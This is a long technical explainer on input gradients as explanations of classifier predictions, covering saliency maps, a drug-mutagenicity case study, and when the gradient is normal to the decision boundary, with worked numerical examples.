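# Input Gradients as Explanations of a Classifier's Decisions

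## What is an input gradient, and how does it explain a prediction?

An input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one chosen model output with respect to every input feature, computed at a particular input. Researchers use it to explain individual decisions of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The prediction is most sensitive to the features with the largest derivatives. The method works for any classifier whose scores change smoothly with the input, including most neural networks, and needs only the trained model and the input. Newer techniques examine what happens inside a network, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find that methods of this family are still widely used on pixels and pieces of text. They judge these methods helpful for triage and debugging but insufficient on their own to explain a model's internal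 computation.

### Scores, labels and the boundary between them

A classifier takes an input $x$ made up of $d$ features, $x_1, \ldots, x_d$, and computes a logit $z_c(x)$ for each class $c$: a raw score, which may be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}},$$

and the label is the class with the highest probability. The softmax keeps the logits in order, so this is also the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so that the label changes from one side to the other.

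Differentiating a classifier's label does not help explain it, because a very small change to the input almost never changes the label. Suppose a mail filter assigns a message a 93% probability of being spam. Changing one feature slightly may raise the probability to 93.1%, but the label stays "spam", so its derivative with respect to that feature is zero. The same holds for every other feature, and for every message that is not on the decision boundary. On the boundary, the label changes abruptly, so the derivative is undefined. More generally, Blondel and Roulet (2024) explain in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that the argmax, the operation that picks out the highest score, is piecewise constant, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. They replace it with the softmax (which they call the softargmax) because the softmax varies smoothly with the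 scores.

So anyone who speaks of "the gradient of the class label" can only mean the gradient of a score behind the label, either a logit or a probability. They also have to say which class. A classifier with ten classes has ten scores, and therefore ten different input gradients at the same input. The usual choice is the score of the class that the model predicts. If $f$ stands for the chosen score and $x_0$ for the input, the input gradient is

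$$\nabla f(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right) \text{ at } x = x_0.$$

The reason for treating these derivatives as an explanation comes from linear models. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a class score of the form $w^\top x + b$, where each feature has one weight and the size of the weight measures how much the feature matters. A deep network has no such list of weights, one per feature. Near a given input, though, a linear function still approximates its score, by the first-order Taylor expansion

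$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)^\top (x - x_0).$$

The gradient plays the same role here as the weights in the linear model, but the approximation is only good close to $x_0$, and the gradient generally differs from one input to another.

Such a list of numbers, one per feature, is called an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features. They distinguish it from interpretability, a property of the whole model, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. A model with millions of weights can have a well-defined input gradient at every input and still be uninterpretable in that sense.

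### One backward pass to the input

Input gradients take little work to compute for neural networks, because the software that trains the networks already computes derivatives. Training uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output, to compute the derivative of an error measure with respect to each weight. To get an input gradient, one keeps the trained weights fixed, starts from a class score instead of the error, and continues the backward pass through the first layer to the input.

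A network small enough to work by hand shows the steps. It has two features, two hidden units and one score:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - 3), \qquad f = 3h_1 + 2h_2.$$

At the input $(2, 1)$, the forward pass gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $f = 3$. The backward pass starts from the score, which changes by 3 for each unit of $h_1$ and by 2 for each unit of $h_2$. The ReLU function, $\max(0, \cdot)$, passes a derivative back unchanged if its argument is positive and sets it to zero if its argument is negative. The first unit is on and the second is off, so the derivatives become 3 and 0. Here $h_1$ rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$ and falls by 1 for each unit of $x_2$, so the input gradient is $(3, -3)$. As a check, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 3 to 3.3.

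At the input $(2, 5)$, the first unit is off and the second is on, and the same procedure gives the gradient $(0, 2)$. Raising $x_2$ increases the score here but lowers it at the previous input, so no single weight for $x_2$ could describe both.

In a larger network with one hidden layer, these steps become matrix products. If $W$ holds the weights from features to hidden units and $v$ the weights from hidden units to the score, then $\nabla f = W^\top D v$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Image networks also have other kinds of layer, for which Simonyan and colleagues give the rules. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and its backward step is another convolution with the filter flipped. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the derivative flows back only to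 the position that held it.

One backward pass computes all $d$ derivatives of a class score, however many features the input has. A second class score needs a second pass. Where backpropagation is not available, Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, suggests estimating a derivative numerically by adding a small amount $h$ to one feature, running the model again, and dividing the change in the output by $h$. This method needs extra runs of the model for every feature, and it does not help with a model whose output is a step function.

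### Reading the numbers

A small increase in a feature raises the chosen score if the derivative is positive and lowers it if the derivative is negative. The absolute value of the derivative is the rate of change. With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so their gradients are exact opposites, and a reader has to know which class a gradient belongs to to interpret its signs.

The size of the gradient also depends on the feature's units. If a hospital records a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, the derivative shrinks by a factor of a thousand, although the model behaves the same. Features therefore need a common scale before their gradients can be compared. For tabular data, analysts usually subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that one unit is one standard deviation of that feature in the training data. A gradient can also be very small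 because the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, where small changes in the features barely affect it.

A feature's derivative measures how the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly, not how much the feature contributed to the prediction. In a linear model, a feature with the value zero adds nothing to the score, but its derivative is still its weight, which may be large. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) saw this with text in *Right for the Right Reasons*, where the gradients were nonzero for words that were absent from the document but would have raised or lowered the probability if added. They count this as an advantage, and it is one for a reader who wants to know what could change the prediction, but explaining how the words in the document add up to the score requires a different quantity.

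The derivative describes how the model's output changes when the input changes slightly, not a causal effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey warn that such quantities become causal only under assumptions about how the data were generated, which authors rarely state and which rarely hold.

What a derivative refers to depends on the kind of data. In a table, it refers to a named column, which makes it easy to interpret. In a colour image, the features are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so every pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three to make a saliency map, an image in which bright pixels mark large derivatives. Keeping the largest is a convention, and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, adds up the absolute values over the channels instead.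 Both methods discard the sign, so the map doesn't show whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the class score.

The derivative for a single pixel is of little use by itself, as Ross and colleagues concede, but the hope is that large derivatives cluster on the object. Simonyan and colleagues tested this with a network that they had trained on 1.2 million images, with class labels but no information about where the object was in each image. They used the saliency map to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in a 2013 object localisation challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object positions. That is respectable for a network that had not been trained to locate objects. But the segmentation step also contributed to this result, and they had added it because the map may catch only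 the most distinctive part of an object.

Text is harder because words are not numbers. One solution is to give every word in a dictionary its own feature, which can be a count, a 0 or 1 for absent or present, or a TF-IDF weight, which is a count adjusted downwards for words that are common everywhere. Each derivative then belongs to a word. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers on film reviews in the 0-or-1 form and averaged the gradients over the 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" had the highest average at 0.096 and "worst" the lowest at −0.160. He also used the averages as the weights of a plain linear classifier, which agreed with the network on about 99.6% of the test reviews. So this network had learned something very close to a weighted word list, and in such a case the average gradient loses little information. Hechtlinger acknowledges that the derivative treats the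 presence of a word as something that can increase by a hundredth, when it can only switch from 0 to 1.

Most neural networks for text instead represent each word by an embedding, a vector of perhaps fifty numbers that the network has learned. Because these numbers mean nothing individually, Hechtlinger combined the fifty derivatives for each word position into their Euclidean length, $\sqrt{g_1^2 + \cdots + g_{50}^2}$, which gives one number per word. That number cannot be negative, so the direction of the effect is lost here too. The highest score can also go to an unexpected word. In one review it went to "ape", from the phrase "ape was outstanding". The network read words three at a time, and Hechtlinger guesses that "was outstanding" influenced the prediction but the first word of the window got the highest value.

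### Where the idea came from

Statisticians had long used sensitivity analysis to study how a result responds to changes in its inputs. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used it to explain single predictions. They objected that existing methods rated a feature's importance over a whole dataset, and that decision trees were the only classifiers whose individual predictions could be explained.

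"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" defines the explanation vector for a two-class model as the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class, $\nabla p(x)$ at $x = x_0$. For several classes, its theoretical definition uses the derivative of the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry counts against the prediction. For classifiers that produce only labels, the method fits a second, smooth classifier to imitate those labels and differentiates that instead. In a test on a nearest-neighbour classifier that separated one species of iris from two others, the vectors showed that one of the two had smaller petals than the target species and the other had larger ones, a distinction that a single "petal size" score for the whole dataset would have missed.

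Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to deep image networks four years later and credited the earlier work. In 2016, Hechtlinger called the idea "seemingly trivial" but wrote that he could find no example of its use for interpretation, although at least these two earlier papers had used it that way. Ross and colleagues used the gradient in training, penalising large derivatives on features that a model should ignore. They also described the gradient as normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary, which is true only under certain conditions. They compared it with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

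### A worked reading: which molecules cause mutations?

Baehrens and colleagues ran the most instructive early test on a problem from drug discovery, because chemists already knew part of the answer. A drug candidate must not be mutagenic (cause mutations in DNA), and the Ames test is the standard laboratory procedure for checking this. The researchers had Ames results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by its counts of 142 kinds of molecular substructure, and rescaled the counts by their mean and variance in the training set. The training set held 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and the other 4,512 formed the test set.

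The model was a Gaussian process classifier. Its raw score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training compounds,

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-w \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ is a training compound, $\alpha_i$ its learned weight, and $w$ sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. A further smooth function, which also takes the model's uncertainty into account, turns this score into a probability. There is no need for backpropagation here, since the derivative of the score has a formula:

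$$\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial x_j} = -2w \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-w \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} (x_j - x_{ij}).$$

Training compounds with positive weights pull the gradient towards themselves, those with negative weights push it away, and very distant ones have little effect. On the test set the area under the curve was 84%, which means the model ranks a random mutagenic compound above a random harmless one 84% of the time. The model is decent but far from perfect, so its gradients were bound to contain some of its errors.

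For every test compound, the researchers computed the gradient of the predicted probability of being mutagenic. They then looked at substructures from a list published by the chemists Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. These were ten "toxicophores", which are known to make molecules mutagenic, and five "detoxicophores", which are known to counteract some of the toxicophores. The model had not been given these labels. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones.

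That check relies on having the list. Baehrens and colleagues also asked whether someone without it could have found the same substructures, and ranked all 142 features by their average gradient. The nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had if they had taken the last five places. Baehrens and colleagues conclude that the gradients could have revealed the established knowledge. That seems right for the detoxicophores but a little generous for the toxicophores. Their mean rank of 19 implies that at least fourteen other features ranked above the lowest toxicophore, and a chemist starting from the ranking alone would have needed laboratory work to tell those features from the toxicophores.

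The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contain it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. Its near-zero gradient correctly reflected how little the model responded to it, but a chemist who took the gradient as a measure of toxicity would have concluded that a dangerous substructure was harmless.

Epoxides, another of the ten, have positive gradients on average over the test set, so more epoxide groups generally mean a higher predicted risk. Baehrens and colleagues then separated out the steroids, a class of compounds that have a backbone of four fused carbon rings and include many hormones. Among compounds containing an epoxide, almost all the non-steroids had positive gradients, while almost all the steroids had gradients just below zero. The model had learned a real exception, as toxicologists had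 described the immunity of steroids to epoxides in 1983. A global ranking would mislead anyone working on a steroid drug because it puts epoxides near the top of the toxicophores, whereas the gradient at that molecule correctly shows that the epoxide makes almost no difference.

The same comparison showed a weaker pattern for aliphatic nitrosamine, which also seemed to raise the predicted risk less in steroids than in many other compounds. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature. The gradient can't be used to tell whether the pattern is a fact about steroids or a quirk of the model.

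## When is the gradient a normal to the decision boundary?

Ross and colleagues call the input gradient "a vector normal to the model's decision boundary" at the input, and illustrate this with small two-dimensional datasets of two and three classes. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) repeats the claim. Taken literally, the claim only makes sense for an input on the boundary, since a surface has normals only at its own points, and almost no input lies exactly on the boundary. A looser reading is that the gradient is parallel to the normal at the nearest point of the boundary. This is true of linear two-class models, but for other models it can be nearly true or badly wrong.

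### The surface that the gradient is normal to

The gradient is always perpendicular to the level set through the input, which is the set of all inputs with the same score, $\{x : f(x) = f(x_0)\}$. To see why, take any smooth curve $\gamma(t)$ that stays inside this set and passes through $x_0$ at $t = 0$. The score does not change along the curve, so its derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, and the chain rule gives

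$$0 = \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) \Big|_{t=0} = \nabla f(x_0)^\top \gamma'(0).$$

Here $\gamma'(0)$ is the direction in which the curve leaves $x_0$. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to every direction tangent to the level set at $x_0$. This holds for any differentiable score whose gradient at $x_0$ isn't zero.

In a two-class model, the decision boundary is the surface on which the probability is 0.5. If a mail filter gives a message a spam probability of 93%, the gradient at that message is normal to the surface of all messages that get 93%. It need not be normal to the 50% surface, which may run in a different direction.

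Baehrens and colleagues made the weaker claim that the gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, which is true at every input. If $u$ is a unit vector, the score changes along $u$ at the rate $\nabla f(x_0)^\top u$, which is largest when $u$ points along the gradient. But the direction in which the score rises fastest at $x_0$ is not always the shortest way to the boundary.

### Linear models, where the claim holds

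In a linear two-class model with score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and boundary $f(x) = 0$, the level sets of the score are flat and parallel, and the gradient is $w$ at every input, so it's always normal to the boundary. In logistic regression, the gradient of the probability is also normal to the boundary at every input, because the probability is an increasing function of the score and so has the same level sets.

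The distance to the boundary also has a simple formula. A change $r$ that takes $x_0$ to the boundary must satisfy $w^\top r = -f(x_0)$. Since $|w^\top r|$ is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert r \rVert$, no such change can be shorter than

$$\frac{|f(x_0)|}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

and the change that achieves this length is $r = -f(x_0)\, w / \lVert w \rVert^2$, a step straight along the normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this step as the basis of a method for finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image.

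The distance formula works with the linear score but not with the probability. Suppose the score is 4 and $w$ has length 2, so the boundary is 2 units away. The probability is then about 0.982, which is 0.482 above its value at the boundary, and its gradient has length 0.035. Dividing that difference by the gradient's length gives a distance of 13.6. The gradient's direction is still right, but the probability flattens out away from the boundary, so using its slope at the input overestimates the distance.

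### A curved boundary

Suppose a classifier computes the score $f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$ and labels an input positive when the score is positive. The boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 units from the centre along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. The gradient is $(2x_1, 8x_2)$.

At the input $x_0 = (1, 0.5)$, the score is $-2$ and the gradient is $(2, 4)$. The line from an input to the nearest point $q$ on a smooth boundary must meet the boundary at a right angle, so $q$ satisfies $f(q) = 0$ and $q - x_0 = t\,\nabla f(q)$ for some number $t$. The solution is $q \approx (1.11, 0.83)$. The normal there is about $(2.2, 6.7)$, which is 8 degrees away from the gradient at the input. The input $(0.2, 0.1)$ lies in the same direction from the centre, so its gradient points the same way, but it's much further from the boundary and the angle between its gradient and the normal at its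 nearest boundary point is larger.

| Input | Gradient | Nearest boundary point | Angle between gradient and normal | True distance | Distance by the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (2, 4) | (1.11, 0.83) | 8° | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.26, 0.99) | 23° | 0.89 | 4.38 |

A straight line along the gradient from $(0.2, 0.1)$ crosses the ellipse after 0.95 units, only 6% further than the shortest route, so a direction that is 23 degrees off is still quite a good way to reach the boundary. But the linear formula overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of almost five, because the score is nearly flat close to the centre and gets steeper further out. At the centre, the gradient is zero and has no direction, although the nearest boundary points are just one unit away.

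For an explanation, though, the direction matters more than the length of the route. Judged by the gradient at $(0.2, 0.1)$, $x_2$ is twice as important as $x_1$. Judged by the normal at the nearest boundary point, it is about fifteen times as important. A reader who used the gradient to learn which feature separates this input from the other class would rank the two features correctly but greatly underestimate the relative importance of $x_2$.

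The gradient can be parallel to the normal at the nearest boundary point even when the boundary is curved. With the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 4$, the level sets are circles around the origin, and the two are parallel at every point except the origin. In general, the angle between them depends on how much the gradient turns between the input and the boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2022) shows that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the input, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that point. The actual difference in trained networks has to be measured.

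### More than two classes

With several classes, even an input on the boundary can have a gradient that isn't normal to it. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set where their logits are equal and higher than all the others. On that set the function $z_i - z_j$ is zero, so by the level-set argument the normal is

$$\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j.$$

The decision boundary is a level set of the difference between the two logits. Either logit can change along the boundary as long as the other changes by the same amount, so the gradient of one logit alone is not necessarily normal to it.

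The gradient of a probability mixes all the logits. To derive it, take the logarithm of the softmax, $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and differentiate both sides:

$$\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i} = \nabla z_i - \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k} \nabla z_k}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k.$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ gives

$$\nabla p_i = p_i \Big( \nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Big).$$

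Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, reach the same formula with the quotient rule. Because the probabilities sum to one, it's possible to rewrite it as

$$\nabla p_i = p_i \sum_{k \neq i} p_k \, (\nabla z_i - \nabla z_k),$$

which is easier to interpret. Each bracket is the normal direction for one pair of classes, and the probability's gradient adds up these directions with more weight on the more probable rivals. With two classes there is only one bracket, so on the boundary the gradient is exactly normal. With three or more, it's normal to the boundary with one rival only if the other rivals have negligible probability or happen to pull in the same direction.

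Take a model with two features and the logits $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_2$ and $z_3 = 0$. At the input $(0.69, 0.69)$ the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so this input lies on the boundary between the first two classes. The logit gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the normal is $(1, -1)$. The formula gives

$$\nabla p_1 = 0.4 \, \big[ (1, 0) - 0.4\,(1, 0) - 0.4\,(0, 1) \big] = (0.24, -0.16),$$

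which is about 11 degrees away from the normal. The first logit's gradient, $(1, 0)$, is 45 degrees away.

The third class causes the error. The boundary between the first two classes is the line $x_1 = x_2$. Moving up that line lowers the third class's probability and raises the other two probabilities equally. At $(1, 1)$, the first two classes each have a probability of 0.42. Since $p_1$ changes along the boundary, the boundary isn't a level set of $p_1$. If the third class had a probability of only 0.02, the error would shrink to about 1 degree.

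A single logit's gradient has a worse defect. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The labels and decision boundaries therefore stay the same too, but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$. In the example, adding $5x_2$ to each logit changes the first logit's gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. The new gradient suggests that $x_2$ strongly favours the first class, although raising $x_2$ still lowers that class's probability. The added term cancels in the difference $\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2$.

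Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are meaningless. The algebra proves that a classifier's decisions don't determine its logit gradients, but ordinary training may not produce arbitrary ones. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the gradients of standard networks look well structured. Lerma and Lucas worry that, in practice, two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities around an input but very different logit gradients.

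Experiments provide evidence that the difference between logits matters in real image networks. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, changed images slightly in directions based on different gradients, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with nine networks on the ImageNet validation set. They raised or lowered each colour value according to the sign of its derivative, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Following the gradient of the target class's logit mainly raised that logit. Subtracting the gradient of the strongest rival's logit, which gives the direction normal to the boundary between the two classes, instead raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. Subtracting an average of all the rivals' gradients,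 weighted by their probabilities, also raised both, and Wang and Wang show that this is equivalent to differentiating the target's probability. Subtracting an unweighted average did not help much, presumably because the one or two serious rivals have little weight among a thousand classes.

The class with the second-highest logit doesn't always have the nearest decision boundary. For a linear model with several classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance from the input to the boundary between the predicted class $i$ and each other class $k$ as $|z_k - z_i| / \lVert w_k - w_i \rVert$, where $z_k$ and $w_k$ are the logit and weight vector of class $k$, and take the smallest. If one class has a logit 1 lower than the predicted class and the difference in weights has length 0.5, its boundary is 2 units away. If another class has a logit 3 lower and the difference has length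 3, its boundary is only 1 unit away. The smallest change that reaches a boundary is therefore along the normal to the second class's boundary, although the model assigns that class a lower probability.

### ReLU networks

Unlike the ellipse, a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the diagonal matrix $D$ in the backward pass stays the same, so the logits are linear functions of the input and their gradients are constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region.

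Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, so *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes the region around an input as the intersection of as many half-spaces as the network has hidden units. Ross and colleagues used hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, which gives 80 inequalities, although many may be redundant. The region is convex with flat faces, and *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that crossing a face normally switches exactly one unit on or off. Two neighbouring regions can still have the same linear function, so *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that the network may be linear over an area larger than one region.

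Inside one region, the boundary between two classes is flat too, since it is the set where two linear functions are equal. If the region around an input contains part of this boundary, the difference between the two classes' logit gradients at that input is exactly normal to it. With more than two classes, the gradient of a probability varies within the region because the weights $p_k$ in the mixture change from input to input.

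The trouble starts when the region contains no piece of the boundary. The linear function still reaches zero somewhere if its gradient isn't zero, but it may do so outside the region, where the network computes a different function. A network with three hidden units and one score shows how misleading this can be:

$$f = \max(0,\, x_1) - \max(0,\, x_1 - 2) + 4\max(0,\, x_2 - 1) - 4,$$

again with a positive label where $f > 0$. At the input $(1, 0.8)$ only the first unit is on. The score is $-3$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ appears to be irrelevant. In this region the score equals $x_1 - 4$, and extending that function puts the boundary at $x_1 = 4$. But the second unit switches on at $x_1 = 2$ and cancels any further increase. At $(4, 0.8)$ the score is $-2$, and no increase in $x_1$ alone will ever change the label. The nearest real boundary point is about $(1.22, 1.69)$, with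 a normal proportional to $(1, 4)$. The gradient is 76 degrees away from it and misses the feature that matters most.

Wang and colleagues describe this failure in general terms, noting that the gradient may be normal only to the extension of a boundary piece from some other part of the input space. Attacks on networks usually work better when they recompute the gradient after each step than when they take one large step, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure happens often. This evidence is indirect, because a single step can also fail by having the wrong length, as it would with the ellipse.

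Finding the real nearest boundary requires searching many regions. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) uses such a search to check whether any change up to a given size could alter a network's label. The algorithm starts in the input's own region and looks for a boundary within the given distance. If it finds one, it projects the input onto the flat surface that extends this boundary piece and runs the network at the projected point. A different label there proves that the network is not robust. If the label is the same, the projection has landed on an extension, and the algorithm returns "unknown" because part of the real piece might still be within range. If no boundary is close enough, it moves on to the neighbouring regions. In tests on eight networks with 100 inputs each, the algorithm returned "unknown" for between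 zero and seven inputs per network. These networks were all trained for robustness or easier verification, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary ones. An exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues note that finding the exact nearest boundary piece of a piecewise-linear network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### The effect of units

"Perpendicular" and "nearest" both depend on how one measures distance, and therefore on the units of the features. Suppose a linear model flags a patient as high-risk if

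$$0.05 \times \text{weight in kg} - 2 \times \text{height in m} - 0.1$$

is positive. A patient who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 80 kg has a score of 0.5. The derivative is $-2$ for height and 0.05 for weight, so height comes first by a wide margin. If the hospital records height in centimetres, the same model has a derivative of $-0.02$ for height, and weight comes first.

The smallest change that removes the flag follows the normal, so it also depends on the units. The last row of the table uses each feature's standard deviation as its unit, assuming these are 10 cm and 15 kg.

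| Unit of height and weight | Derivatives (height, weight) | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Metre, kilogram | (−2, 0.05) | 25 cm taller, 6 g lighter |
| Centimetre, kilogram | (−0.02, 0.05) | 3.4 cm taller, 8.6 kg lighter |
| Standard deviation of each | (−0.2, 0.75) | 1.7 cm taller, 9.3 kg lighter |

All three rows are correct. Stretching one axis of a graph keeps the boundary line in place relative to the patients, but it doesn't preserve right angles, so the normal after stretching corresponds to a different combination of height and weight. This is another reason to put features on a common scale. Standard deviations are a sensible unit for tabular data, but not the only one. They treat a typical height difference between patients as equal to a typical weight difference, whether or not either is easy to change. Pixels cause less difficulty because they normally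 share a scale.

Adding a constant to a feature does not change the gradient if the classifier is adjusted to compensate. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0, and finds that their gradient maps are identical. Similarly, switching a temperature from Celsius to kelvin does not change the derivative with respect to temperature, but switching to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 5/9.

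### What the normal is good for

The normal to the nearest part of the boundary gives the direction of the smallest change that flips the label, with distance measured in the chosen units. For the gradient at the input to give this direction, the model must be linear far enough around the input. For a two-class score with its boundary at zero, linearity throughout the ball of radius $|f(x_0)| / \lVert \nabla f(x_0) \rVert$ around the input is sufficient. The nearest boundary point then lies on the edge of that ball, directly along the gradient if the score is negative and against it if the score is positive. With several classes, the same test applies to the difference between the predicted class's logit and each rival's.

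When the model isn't linear over that distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the linear step, compute new gradients at the point it reaches, and repeat until the label changes. They then lengthen the total change by 2% so that it clears the boundary. On two ImageNet networks, the change averaged 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's own length. A one-step method that moves every pixel by the same amount needed changes more than ten times as long. Part of that gap arises because the one-step method used a single step size for all images, large enough to change the network's label on 90% of them.

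The procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest change, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. For example, its first step from $(0.2, 0.1)$ is 4.38 units long and ends at $(2.16, 4.02)$, far outside the ellipse. The procedure stops there because the label has changed, although the step is almost five times as long as necessary.

The smallest change that reaches the boundary also depends on how size is measured. If a linear score is $-2$ and its gradient is $(3, 1)$, the change with the smallest ordinary length is $(0.6, 0.2)$. The change that keeps the largest change to any one feature as small as possible is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which depends only on the signs of the derivatives and the sum of their sizes. The change with the smallest total of absolute changes raises the first feature by 0.67 and leaves the second alone. All three can be computed from the gradient, but only the first is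 along the normal.

Baehrens and colleagues followed the gradient on 16×16-pixel images of handwritten digits, which a classifier had to sort into twos and eights. They computed the gradient of their smooth approximation of the classifier at each digit, then took equal steps in that direction towards the other class, without recomputing the gradient. Many of the resulting images are easy to interpret. For some twos, the change adds exactly the strokes missing from an eight. But some eights never turned into twos. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that these digits lay deep inside the cloud of eights, far from the boundary.

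## How close is the gradient to the boundary's normal in trained networks?

The gradient at an input is close to the boundary's normal if the gradient changes little between the input and the nearest boundary point. In ordinary image networks that point is usually very close to the input, but the gradient can still change a lot over a tiny distance. Wang and colleagues, who proved the bound mentioned earlier, also measured the difference between the gradient and the normal in networks trained with and without protection against small changes to the input.

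### A bound on the difference

Let $g(x) = \nabla f(x)$ be the input gradient, and let $x'$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$, at distance $d$. Suppose there is a number $\lambda$ such that, for every point $y$ within distance $d$ of $x$,

$$\lVert g(y) - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert y - x \rVert.$$

This is a local Lipschitz condition, and the proposition of Wang and colleagues is that the normal $n$ at the nearest boundary point then satisfies

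$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda d.$$

The proof uses the fact that the boundary in a two-class model is a level set of $f$, so the gradient at $x'$ is normal to it and we can take $n = g(x')$. Since $x'$ is at distance $d$ from $x$, the condition applies with $y = x'$, which gives the result.

With several classes, the proof works only if $f$ is the difference between the logits of the two classes that meet at $x'$. Wang and colleagues use only the logit of the predicted class, whose gradient is generally not normal to the boundary. Replacing it with the difference fixes the proposition but not their experiments, which measure how much one logit's gradient changes on the way to the boundary, not how far that gradient is from the true normal.

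The bound is on the difference between two vectors, which includes any difference in their lengths. An explanation depends mainly on direction. No vector at an angle $\theta$ to $g(x)$ can be closer to it than $\lVert g(x) \rVert \sin\theta$, so if $\lambda d$ is smaller than the gradient's length, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lambda d}{\lVert g(x) \rVert}.$$

If $\lambda d$ is larger than the gradient's length, the proposition guarantees nothing about direction.

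The ellipse with the score $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$ shows how tight the bound is. Its gradient, $(2x_1, 8x_2)$, changes by at most 8 per unit of distance, so $\lambda = 8$. At the input $(1, 0.5)$, which is 0.35 units from the boundary, the bound on the gradient's change is 2.80 and the actual change is 2.66. But the bound guarantees only that the angle is at most 39 degrees, while the actual angle is 8 degrees. At $(0.2, 0.1)$, the bound is 7.1, which exceeds the gradient's length of 0.89, so it guarantees nothing about direction, although the actual angle is only 23 degrees.

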